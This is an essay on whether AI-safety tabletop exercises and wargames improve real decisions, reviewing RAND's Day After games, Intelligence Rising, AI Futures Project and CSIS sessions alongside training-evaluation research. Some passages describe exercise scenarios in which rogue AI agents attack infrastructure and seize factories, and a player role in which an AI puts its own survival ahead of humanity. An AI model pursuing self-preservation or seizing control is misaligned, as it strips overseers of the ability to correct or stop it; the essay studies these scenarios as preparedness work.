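# Measuring whether AI safety tabletop exercises improve real decisions

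## What a tabletop exercise is and what success would mean

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which participants talk through their response to an invented crisis, without moving real people or equipment. For example, a fire chief, a hospital manager and a mayor might hear that a chlorine tanker has overturned outside town and tell each other what they would do. Emergency services and hospitals hold such sessions routinely, and armed forces have long used a similar exercise, the war game.

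More recently, governments, think tanks and AI companies have started using the format for crises that involve AI. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes US representatives weighing responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". RAND, an American policy research organisation, says on its page *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and others for disruption by advanced AI.

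The organisers of a tabletop exercise hope it will lead someone to make better decisions later. Those decisions come months or years afterwards, often elsewhere, so a lively session is weak evidence that the exercise worked.

### Talking through a response and carrying one out

American emergency planners follow a common doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based ones. Tabletop exercises are discussion-based, as are seminars (mostly lectures), workshops (where a group drafts a plan or other document) and games (structured play under rules, often between teams). In operations-based exercises, people carry out the response instead of describing it. A drill checks a single function. In a functional exercise, a command staff responds to a simulated crisis in real time, usually without moving actual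 resources. A full-scale exercise does move them.

Two exercises in Manchester in March 2017 show the difference between a tabletop and a real-time exercise. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop in which 108 healthcare responders, mainly commanders, worked out how a region's health services would cope with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, Exercise Socrates ran in real time. Ambulance services had to distribute 187 simulated casualties from an attack on Manchester airport, and hospitals practised triage on the patient information as it arrived.

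Elsa was a tabletop exercise, the easier kind to organise. A tabletop can also compress time, so that a group covers the first hour and the third day of a disaster in one morning, and the facilitator can remind everyone that nobody will take the blame for a bad decision. The drawback is that participants only have to say what they would do. A commander who says she would ring the blood service does not find out that the number on her list no longer works. Skryabina and colleagues note that practice under pressure has exposed many errors that discussion had missed.

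### How an AI session runs

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is a convenient example. It belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do essentially any intellectual task a person can, though researchers dispute the definition. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with different participants.

Each participant plays a senior official on the committee that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a huge cyberattack that has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it, so the group debates the likely culprit and then agrees on advice for the president.

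Then the scenario jumps forward a week, and the participants learn that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They must advise again. The twist matters because a group that suspected China in the first round may have wanted military moves in the Taiwan Strait, and it now needs China's help to lock down networks. At the end, the facilitator asks everyone to judge their first-round advice in hindsight. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation.

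Other designs are slower and more like board games. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), players negotiated as governments and technology companies over four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. In one version, a dice roll determined whether a research project succeeded. The facilitator announced the new state of the world between turns. At the end, the facilitator revealed whatever had been hidden and asked players what had surprised them. Under the American doctrine this is a game, but people in AI policy commonly call both kinds tabletop exercises.

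### Three purposes, three tests

Avin and colleagues advise designers to decide on the exercise's objective first. This is good advice for evaluators too, because people run these exercises for at least three reasons, and success means something different for each.

When an organiser wants to teach the participants, the exercise succeeds if they gain knowledge or skills and use them when it matters.

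An institution may also run a tabletop exercise to test its plans. The exercise can then succeed even if every participant struggles, provided that their struggles reveal a real fault in the plan and someone fixes it. Whether the participants learned anything or enjoyed the session is secondary.

Analysts may also run an exercise to gather insight for themselves. Smith and colleagues wanted to find out which judgements participants would try to make, which capabilities they would wish for and which response plans they thought someone should write. Such an exercise succeeds if the analysts learn something true that they would otherwise have missed and it reaches someone who can use it, even if the participants don't change. It can be hard to tell whether a finding is true. The developers of Intelligence Rising, another AI strategy game, warned that "a race dynamic generally emerges between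 tech firms", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players may be discovering a pressure that real companies face, or they may be acting out articles they have all read about an AI race.

AI exercises lean towards insight partly because there is nothing to test. Manchester's hospitals had a draft plan for distributing casualties, but participants in the Robot Insurgency runs believed the United States had not yet done the thinking that a comparable plan would require.

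One session can serve several purposes, and RAND's page lists preparing policymakers, testing strategies and informing policy together. These purposes conflict, for instance over whom to invite. Of the 12 participants in the third Robot Insurgency run, nine were junior analysts and none was a current or former principal, meaning an official of the most senior rank. Teaching that group makes sense, but it is a weaker source of evidence about what cabinet members would want in a crisis. An organiser who claims to have achieved several purposes should provide separate evidence for each.

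### Kirkpatrick's four levels

Company trainers met much the same difficulty in the 1950s. Donald Kirkpatrick, who taught supervisors at the University of Wisconsin, published four articles on it in a trade journal in 1959 and 1960, and traced them in *The Four Levels Are Still Relevant* (2010) to his doctoral dissertation of 1954. Each article dealt with one kind of outcome:

- Reaction: how well the trainees liked the course.
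- Learning: what knowledge or skill they took from it.
- Behaviour: what they did differently on the job.
- Results: what the organisation gained, such as lower costs or staff turnover.

Trainers and academics turned these into "the Kirkpatrick model", which surprised Kirkpatrick. He said in an interview for *The Long View* that he "never called them four levels or a model of any kind".

Kirkpatrick (1960) warned in *Techniques for Evaluating Training Programs* that the bottom level shows little. A training director with glowing feedback forms should feel proud but also humble, he wrote, because "there is still no assurance that any learning has taken place". Even when people do learn, they may not change their behaviour. Kirkpatrick's third article (1960) describes Herman, a foreman he watched on a one-week course in human relations, who was first to raise his hand for every hard question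 and knew all the answers. Kirkpatrick was impressed, but his cousin, who worked under Herman, reported that Herman practised none of it and bullied his crew. The article concluded that knowing a principle and using it may be very different things.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) refined the scheme by splitting reactions into affective reactions (did you like it?) and utility reactions (will it help you do your job?). It also separated what people can do at the end of a course from how they use the training back at work, and reserved the term "transfer" for the latter. A role play that goes well on the last day therefore counts as learning. For most courses, evaluation stopped at reactions. According to mid-1990s industry figures quoted in the paper, companies collected reactions for over 90% of courses, tested learning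 in about a third and checked behaviour in about a tenth. They measured results for almost none, although some 30 to 45% of companies reported doing so for at least some of their training.

### From the room to the crisis

Skryabina and colleagues propose the four levels as a framework for judging emergency exercises, which fits the teaching purpose well but the others badly. Kirkpatrick was thinking of a trainee who returns to a job, whereas an exercise can also change things through written findings, as when an analyst writes up a weakness and an official who did not attend rewrites the plan. An account of how an exercise might matter therefore needs six steps.

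| Step | What one could observe | What could break | Nearest Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scores on a form at the end | People enjoy a session that taught them nothing | Reaction |
| Beliefs | Answers to the same questions before and after | Opinions drift back within weeks, or move towards something false | Learning |
| Decisions in play | What participants choose in the scenario | People choose differently when nothing is at stake | Learning, in the sense of "can do" |
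| Written findings | The after-action report | The writers record what they expected to hear, or leave out what embarrasses | None |
| Changed plans | A revised procedure, a new budget line, a completed repair | Nobody owns the recommendation, or its owner leaves | Results, loosely |
| Conduct in a real crisis | What people and institutions do | The crisis looks nothing like the scenario, or the people who practised have moved on | Behaviour, then results |

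An after-action report describes the strengths and failings that an exercise or a real response revealed. American doctrine pairs it with an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions drawn from the report, each with an owner and a date. Together they are meant to turn findings into changes. Skryabina and colleagues cite evidence that this often doesn't happen, with the same lessons recurring across exercises and in real incidents. This suggests that organisations write the lessons down but do not act on them.

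The steps do not form a single causal chain. Beliefs can directly affect conduct if the official who changed her mind is on duty when the crisis comes. Findings can affect conduct through plans, even if every participant has forgotten the exercise. A participant can hate the session and still expose the flaw that matters. High ratings cause little by themselves, although Kirkpatrick thought that bored people learn less and that one superintendent's complaint to the plant manager could end a course. Good evidence at one step therefore cannot stand in for evidence at the next. Satisfied participants may have learned nothing, and an excellent report may go unused.

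Conduct in a real crisis is the step everyone cares about, but it is also the step with the least to observe. Skryabina and colleagues say that little evidence connects exercises to real responses mainly because mass casualty incidents are rare and unpredictable. There is even less evidence for the crises in AI scenarios, since events such as a Robot Insurgency have not happened.

### What would have happened anyway

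An exercise can look successful at every step and still make no difference. Suppose participants praise it, their opinions shift, the report recommends a new office for analysing AI attacks, and a year later the office exists. The same people might have set up the same office without the exercise. The effect of an exercise is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the exercise. Nobody can observe both, because an institution either held the exercise or did not.

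Guessing at an exercise's effect is especially risky with AI, because the people who attend are seldom a fair sample and the news can also change their minds. Smith and colleagues first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others who had shown an interest in the subject. Such people would have read and argued about AI that year anyway. By October 2026, three months after the lawmakers' war game, Curi was describing reported breaches at two South Korean banks by an attacker who allegedly used AI tools. If one of those lawmakers now pushes for better cyber defences, it is hard to tell whether the war game or the breaches prompted it.

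The same problem arises with institutions. They tend to run exercises on what they already worry about, and under the American doctrine planners are meant to choose topics from risk assessments and the failures of past incidents. The organisers of Exercise Elsa wanted staff to try out a new plan for distributing casualties. If the region had later handled a disaster well, some of the credit would have belonged to the plan, which existed before the exercise.

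The usual remedy is a control group of comparable people who did not take part, or did something else. In his third article, Kirkpatrick recommends one, along with measurements before and after the training and an appraisal at least three months later. The studies he collected show why a control group matters. At a small insurance company in 1950 and 1951, a researcher surveyed the subordinates of newly trained supervisors before and after the course, with no control group. Anything else that changed in the office during those months would have looked like an effect of training. Evaluators at the Republic Aviation Corporation compared supervisors who had taken a programme with others due to take it the following year. The second group gives some idea of how the first would have behaved without training, unless the company sent its most motivated supervisors first.

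Success also depends on what the exercise is compared with. Without it, officials might have spent the two hours on ordinary work or read a ten-page briefing on the same scenario. An exercise that improves decisions much more than ordinary work may do no better than the briefing, which costs less and can reach a thousand people instead of a dozen.

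## What organisers of AI exercises record today

Organisers of AI exercises mostly record what players said during the session, and a few also publish comments that players made afterwards. These records provide a fair amount of evidence on two of the six steps, decisions in play and written findings, but little on ratings and beliefs. No organiser appears to have published players' answers to the same questions before and after a session, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such answers from 89 people at a Harvard event. Nobody seems to have followed up with players months later to find out what they did differently.

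### RAND's Day After games

RAND probably runs the largest programme and publishes a lot about it. According to RAND's Rich Girven, by October 2025 its team had held 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, and players had spent more than 1,400 hours on them in total. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. The programme has kept growing. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) drew on 26 games about economic and social upheaval alone, run between April 2025 and May 2026.

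Smith and colleagues, who ran the Robot Insurgency scenario, kept sessions short so that they could repeat them. They wanted to hear from many kinds of people because nobody knows which expertise an AGI crisis would call for. Each session had 10 to 16 players, and the crisis was set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like the present.

In RAND's exercises, a dedicated notetaker listens for key issues (the judgements on which the group's advice depends), capabilities that players wish the government had, and playbooks (RAND's word for ready-made response plans). The notetaker records what players say outright and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report under those three headings. This suits RAND's purpose, but the headings don't cover changes in players' views, such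 as when a player arrives thinking rogue AI is science fiction and leaves worried about it.

The four Robot Insurgency runs yielded seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, some specific enough to give an official questions to put to colleagues. Players wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first but had no such list, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad categories of critical infrastructure. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the rogue AI agents, but nobody knew how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy robots that might be dangerous.

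It is harder to know how much weight the findings deserve as a guide to what senior officials would want. Smith and colleagues deserve credit for publishing who took part:

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
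| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 seats. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, so it is the most interesting one to compare with the others. Readers can't make that comparison, because Smith and colleagues report how many exercises a point came up in but not which ones. For example, one group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks through which the government planned to coordinate its response. The point may be equally true whichever group raised it, but it is better evidence of what officials would notice if it came from the fourth group, whose members have run such responses, than if it came from the third, who were mostly junior analysts.

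Agreement between the groups is also weaker evidence than it looks. All four wanted better ways to work out who was behind an AI-enabled attack, but the designers had hidden the attacker's identity in the first turn, so any group would have spent its time on that. Every group also asked for ways to shut down vulnerable systems selectively, but the first turn already had the government considering a shutdown. Players also judged the best responses to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI agent to be incompatible, which is more informative because the designers apparently didn't write that into the script. The team made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, so some differences between groups may come from those changes.

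RAND's format closes by asking players about their first-round advice in hindsight. This is the closest it comes to asking whether a session changed anyone's mind, but Smith and colleagues do not report the answers. The answers would need careful interpretation, because a player who wanted to confront China and then learned that rogue agents were responsible will naturally regret her advice. Her regret reflects a new fact about an invented attack, whereas what matters for a real crisis is whether she would now be slower to blame China on thin evidence. Even so, outsiders would learn something from a count of how many players would have changed their advice, with their reasons.

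RAND's other reports follow the same pattern. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of an exercise in which China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year and an American company then says it has reached AGI. The report goes slightly further by connecting players' views to their advice. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who stressed safety risks were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

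An evaluator would want that link between beliefs and decisions, but the analysts had to infer both from one conversation. A participant who argues for talks with Beijing may mention safety because it supports the argument, so it is hard to tell whether the belief or the position came first. A short questionnaire before the session would have recorded beliefs separately.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological crisis exercise that used the capabilities and playbooks format. Its players wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. Sytsma reports that players in nearly every session of the economic games warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers. They may have formed this view during the games, but it is a common opinion that they could already have held, and nobody published what they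 thought beforehand.

RAND calls these documents after-action reports, as emergency managers would, but they lack the list of who will do the follow-up work and by when that American emergency management doctrine expects. RAND has no authority over the departments that would do the work, so it could hardly supply such a list.

Smith and colleagues plan to test their findings in future runs of the game. Some players may get the rapid attribution that earlier groups asked for, or a scenario in which critical infrastructure is already protected. Other groups may receive a ready-made playbook to criticise. If players with rapid attribution still give muddled advice, then slow attribution was not the main problem. These tests would show whether what players asked for under pressure helps them in the game, but not whether the exercise changes anything in Washington.

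### Intelligence Rising

RAND mainly aims to learn from its players, while the designers of Intelligence Rising mainly want to teach theirs. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, describes the exercise as a training workshop in which present and future decision-makers experience the tensions of competitive AI development.

In the standard version, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves them all at once. A team can take only two policy actions per turn. It also divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on others. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

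*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising learned from running the game, rather than what players learned. An expert in eliciting judgements led a structured exercise in which the three senior facilitators looked back on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. They considered what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views.

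Facilitators' observations are valuable because someone who has watched 43 groups can tell a recurring pattern from one group's quirk, which a single player cannot. The facilitators saw AI races repeatedly destabilise the world, international agreements form and then come under strain, and cybersecurity prove critical.

These observers were not independent, because they helped decide what happened when teams' plans conflicted, and several of the paper's authors had designed the game. The game starts players in conditions like a race to advanced AI, so races unsurprisingly feature heavily. Looking back over four years also relies on memory, and people remember the dramatic games best. The teams' secret commitments and the running scores could, in principle, provide a turn-by-turn record to check those memories against.

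In February 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wrote that the game's participants had been evaluated and that forthcoming work would discuss the evaluations. These do not appear to have been published since, which is frustrating because they are the most direct evidence of whether the workshop teaches participants anything. For now, the claim that the game exposes players to the complexities of AI governance rests on the facilitators' belief.

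### What players say afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms the best human researchers by the end of 2027. It also runs sessions in which players play through the scenario and try to reach a different ending. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, took part in one and described it in June 2025.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise with about a dozen people around a conference table. One played the American president, another played his chief of staff, and one man represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, which were to put its own survival ahead of humanity whenever the two conflicted.

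Adler states in his title that the session affected him, and there is no reason to doubt it, but his essay can support only limited conclusions. He is one of a dozen players, and someone who found the afternoon dull is unlikely to write an essay about it. He also shares the organisers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so his case is weak evidence of how the session would affect a sceptic. A player who spends an afternoon inventing reasons for an AI to protect itself may also come to find them convincing, whether or not a real system would reason like that. Adler says that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would think up.

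Sentient Futures asked all the players for feedback after a wargame about AGI and animal welfare, which 19 leaders of the animal protection movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the session, which Sentient Futures adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. The organisation chose players for their likely influence on the movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise, from governments and AI companies to meat producers and the media. They played four rounds in three hours. Sentient Futures collected the feedback through a form and published a selection of the comments in paraphrase.

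The game went badly for the animals. The United States banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, campaigns against a Chinese poultry system in Africa barely affected buyers, and the United States and China ended up close to war. One player reported that the game was sad. Another thought the animal organisations had been badly underprepared. A third wrote that the game had shifted them towards thinking that the chance to influence the future for animals was closing fast.

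That third comment is evidence at the step of beliefs, and it concerns strategy, which these leaders decide as part of their jobs. But it isn't clear whether the player formed this view in Warsaw or became surer of it there. Sentient Futures also doesn't say how many of the 19 returned the form, or how many reported no change. A reader can conclude that the game influenced the beliefs of at least one person, but not how many others it influenced.

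It is also unclear whether the players' views became more accurate. Sentient Futures noted that extreme events came to seem less implausible in a game that included an attempt on the president's life, and that real events then echoed the game when a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk the day after the session. One coincidence is almost no evidence that the rest of the scenario was realistic. The organisers say the game was not a prediction and was only as good as the players' ability to imagine other people's perspectives. They still drew advice from it, such as building relationships with AI companies and preparing for sudden donations from newly rich AI employees. A follow-up message to 19 people would be enough to find out whether players' organisations have acted on any of this advice.

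Sentient Futures published the scenario, rules and feedback form for others to reuse, which is more than most organisers do. Another group could run the same game with different people and see whether it ends the same way.

Many smaller sessions leave fewer records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation that the American think tank ran in April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Researchers at Georgia Tech piloted a half-day simulation in which faculty members played governments and companies facing a possible biological attack, cyberattacks and rising global tensions. Both gave people practice with an unfamiliar kind of problem, but the players in both are unlikely to manage a national crisis, so even an excellent follow-up would provide little evidence about official decisions.

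### The organisers' own case

Organisers have a serious argument for running these games before there is proof that they work. Smith and colleagues say that AGI's effects could be enormous but are hard to specify in advance. They expect government policy to develop mainly through crises that force a response, rather than through laws and policies written beforehand, so they think it is useful to plan for those crises now. When nobody understands a problem well enough to model it, a game lets researchers see which factors people with relevant experience treat as important.

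Girven writes that "The goal is not prediction but preparedness". He also calls the sessions a growing empirical base on how people reason about AI under deep uncertainty, and says that they reveal "how decision quality changes as the pace of technology accelerates". The first claim is fair, since the notes record how people reasoned. The second requires a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, which the Robot Insurgency report doesn't contain. Smith and colleagues list what players wanted and where they disagreed, but don't grade the advice. RAND also says that its games help participants refine their decision-making in a crisis, but the programme's notes were never meant to test whether the games teach this.

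Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cite Royal Dutch Shell, which they say came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors thanks to scenario planning, in which a company works through several plausible futures in advance. This is the best-known success story in the field, and it is encouraging because it concerns conduct in a real crisis. But it is one company, and planners tell the story because it went well. Any firms that planned just as carefully and then did badly did not become famous for it. Shell's planning was also part of how the company ran itself, whereas an official who attends a two-hour game goes back to a department that may never hear about it.

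The argument from uncertainty is stronger. It justifies running cheap games and reading the results, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for the hundredth session.

### Exercises behind closed doors

The people with the most power to act on an exercise tend to play in private. On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the war game on AI-enabled cyberattacks that DiMolfetta reported. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosted it. The public could watch half an hour of opening remarks but not the game, according to CSIS's announcement, *Congressional Wargame on AI-Enabled Cyber Threats to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

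House members from both parties played Washington in the war game, and a custom AI agent played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, named after the agent, explains that the agent's training drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence detecting preparations for cyberattacks. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) adds that the members were to consider what would follow if China obtained AI on the level of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line of models.

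A software opponent could make exercises easier to compare. Organisers can run the same agent against a second group and keep an exact log of its moves, which is difficult with a human expert who tires and improvises. The agent would still not play identically each time, and because it is trained on past operations, it may poorly predict what Beijing would do with much better AI.

Secrecy is useful because a member of Congress who fears being quoted in the news will say only what is safe, and the session will then test only her caution. But it also means outsiders must rely on the hosts and the committees for any account of what the members decided in the session. Members are easier to follow up than other players because their votes, bills and hearings are public. A researcher could compare their record on cyber defence before and after July 2026 with that of committee colleagues who missed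 the game, though the keenest members probably attended.

The AI companies' rehearsals are even more private. Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were gaming out a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not say who plays, how long the sessions last or whether anyone writes a report.

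The planning she describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a first disaster. This raises the question of whose decisions the exercises are supposed to improve. A company could count its rehearsal as a success if it had a persuasive proposal ready when a disaster happened, even if its engineers were no quicker at stopping the attack. It could pursue both aims, but it would need draft legislation and meetings with politicians as evidence of the first, and response times and working shutdown procedures as evidence of the second.

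Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they are right, their companies will face a real crisis much sooner than most organisations that hold exercises. Investigators would then want to know what each company had rehearsed, who took part and what they decided to fix, but could find out only if someone at the company had written it down.

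## What participants' ratings predict

Participants' ratings are the easiest data for an organiser to collect. A feedback form takes two minutes, and an average of 4.6 out of 5 looks good in a funding application. Companies hand out similar forms after almost every training course, so researchers have had decades to check whether people who rate a course highly also learn more from it or use more of it at work. The link is weak, though its strength depends on which question the organiser asks.

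### Liking a course and finding it useful

Alliger and colleagues carried out the best-known check of what participants' ratings predict, published as a journal article in 1997 and a US Air Force technical report in 1998. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. They searched for published and unpublished work and found 34 studies that reported how closely different measures of the same training were correlated. The training included boot camp, flight simulators, software courses and courses for life insurance agents, but no emergency exercises.

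The team analysed affective reactions (liking) separately from utility reactions, which came from questions such as "Was the training of practical value?" They put scores that averaged both kinds in a separate category of mixed ratings. For learning, they separated end-of-course knowledge tests from demonstrations of skill.

| First measure | Second measure | Mean correlation | Number of correlations | Who does well on the second measure, per 100 high and 100 low scorers on the first |
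|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the course | Knowledge at the end | .02 | 11 | 51 and 49 |
| Liked the course | Transfer | .07 | 6 | 53.5 and 46.5 |
| Found it useful | Knowledge at the end | .26 | 6 | 63 and 37 |
| Found it useful | Transfer | .18 | 3 | 59 and 41 |
| Mixed rating | Transfer | .21 | 9 | 60.5 and 39.5 |
| Knowledge at the end | Transfer | .11 | 16 | 55.5 and 44.5 |
| Skill shown on the course | Transfer | .18 | 7 | 59 and 41 |

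A correlation is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. The last column converts each correlation into numbers of people in a hypothetical group of 200 trainees. Half of the trainees score high on the first measure and half score low, and 100 of the 200 do well on the second. If the measures were unrelated, 50 high scorers and 50 low scorers would do well. With a correlation of r, 50 + 50r high scorers and 50 − 50r low scorers would do well.

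How much participants liked a course therefore gives an organiser almost no information about what they learned or will use. A correlation of .07 means that ratings account for about 0.5% of the variance in how trainees perform back at work (transfer). A prediction that the happier half of the room will apply the training would be right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Perceived usefulness is a better predictor, with a correlation of .18. That accounts for about 3% of the variance, and a manager with hundreds of trainees might notice a split of 59 against 41. But the .18 is based on only three correlations. The mixed ratings, which include questions about usefulness, give it some support, since their .21 is based on nine. However, three correlations between usefulness and skill shown on the course gave a figure of only .03. That link should be stronger if the people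 who find a course useful are the ones who have mastered it.

Trainees' opinions of usefulness predicted transfer better than a knowledge test did, which the team had not expected. They suggest that a test measures only whether someone knows the material, while a trainee judging its usefulness also thinks about the job she is going back to. She may know, for example, that her manager will never let her try the new method. This makes sense, but one of the two figures comes from only three correlations, so the gap between .18 and .11 could also be due to chance.

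Random error in the measures explains little of why the correlations are so low. Alliger and colleagues also pooled the measures' reliabilities, which would be 1 if the measures contained no random error, and found averages of .82 for liking and .86 for both usefulness and transfer. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It raises the correlation between liking and transfer from .07 to about .08, and the correlation between usefulness and transfer from .18 to about .21.

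A mismatch of subject matter seems to explain more. The average correlation was .16 (across 45 correlations) when both measures closely matched what the course had taught, and .04 (across 42) when one of them did not. The comparison is partly circular, because most of the measures that did not match were ratings. Still, it suggests that a general question about "today's session" is unlikely to predict a specific later act, such as whether a participant checked who can authorise a network shutdown.

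### What later reviews found

A larger review, *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions* (Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues, 2008), found that ratings of liking and usefulness did not differ in how they related to learning. This weakens the evidence for the gap between .02 and .26, which was based on 17 correlations in all. *Trainee Reactions* (2022), a research summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD) in the United States, reports that both kinds of rating had a modest relation to knowledge at the end of a course and none to knowledge tested later.

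The advantage of usefulness ratings over liking ratings holds up better for transfer, meaning whether people apply their training afterwards. *Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies of what predicts transfer, and QIC-WD reports that it found a modest link with usefulness ratings and none with liking ratings. An organiser who can ask only one question should therefore still ask about usefulness, because the answer has some bearing on what participants do later, but she should not take it as a sign of how much they learned.

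Sitzmann and colleagues found that the instructor's style best predicted trainees' ratings, with a correlation of .66, followed by the amount of human interaction at .56. Instructors get high ratings when they make eye contact, use people's names, tell personal stories and joke. Anxious trainees give lower ratings, and agreeable trainees give higher ones.

This is a problem for anyone who judges tabletop exercises by their feedback forms. In a tabletop exercise, a dozen people talk for two hours with a facilitator who was probably chosen for being good with groups. Almost everything about this format raises ratings, whatever the participants learn. If an organiser asked people to rate a tabletop and a ten-page briefing on the same scenario, the tabletop would have a large advantage for reasons unrelated to later decisions.

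Ratings do predict gains in motivation and confidence during a course fairly well. In the same review, the standardised coefficients were .51 for motivation and .24 for people's confidence in their own ability. Motivation is useful because someone who leaves an exercise keen to fix a plan is more likely to start. The value of confidence is less certain. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011), a review of what helps people apply training at work, reports that confident trainees generally apply more of what they learned. But it also cites a 2006 study by Vancouver and Kendall in which confidence, examined at the level of the individual, was associated with less motivation and worse performance, perhaps because people who feel ready stop preparing. An official who feels ready for an AI crisis after a two-hour exercise may therefore not be better prepared than one who leaves worried.

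### Asking people how much they learned

Many forms ask questions such as "How much did you learn today?" Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) found in *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* that people's estimates of their own knowledge correlated most strongly with their motivation and satisfaction, and only moderately with what they actually knew. Yet nearly a third of the evaluation studies they examined had presented such estimates as evidence of learning.

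Armstrong and Fukami, in a commentary also titled *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*, report that the evidence base covers 166 studies and 41,237 learners, of whom 75% were university students, 21% employees and 4% military personnel. Students may judge their own knowledge less accurately than experienced officials do, or more accurately, since they get marks back every few weeks. Learners' estimates tracked their knowledge best when they had practised estimating and then found out how accurate they had been. Participants in a single tabletop exercise don't get that practice.

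Armstrong and Fukami note that people judge what they currently know more accurately than how much they have learned, probably because the second judgment requires them to remember how little they knew before. "I could explain to a colleague how our agency would be told about an AI-enabled attack" is therefore a better questionnaire item than "I learned a lot about AI-enabled attacks".

Other reviews have found similar accuracy for self-judgement in general. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* pooled studies of how well people estimate their own performance on tasks and found a correlation of .32. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities* combined 22 meta-analyses, covering abilities from languages to sport and medical skills, and their correlations ranged from .09 to .63. By the earlier arithmetic, a correlation of .32 means that 66 of every 100 people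 who rate themselves highly do well, compared with 34 of every 100 who rate themselves low. Self-ratings therefore predict performance much better than liking does, but they are still wrong about a third of the time.

Beginners' ratings may be especially unreliable. *Learning More Than You Can Know*, a paper in *Management Science*, states in its subtitle that introductory education makes people overrate their knowledge. A politician's first AI exercise is introductory education, so her answer to "Do you now understand the risks?" deserves less weight than the same answer from a specialist.

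### Comparing two exercises

All the correlations between ratings and transfer compare individual trainees. They measure whether trainees who gave a course a 5 tended to use more of it afterward than trainees who gave the same course a 3. A funder usually wants to know whether an exercise that averaged 4.6 is better than one that averaged 3.9, and these correlations don't settle that.

If people on the same course rate it differently mostly because of temperament, with cheerful people giving 5s to everything, ratings within a course would predict nothing. Average ratings might still reflect real differences in quality between exercises, because each group contains both cheerful and less cheerful people, and their temperaments would roughly cancel out. If exercise A averages 4.6 and exercise B averages 3.9, A might be better. But B could as easily be the more useful exercise. A might have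 had the funnier facilitator, while B's scenario exposed how little everyone knew, which is unpleasant at the time and more useful later.

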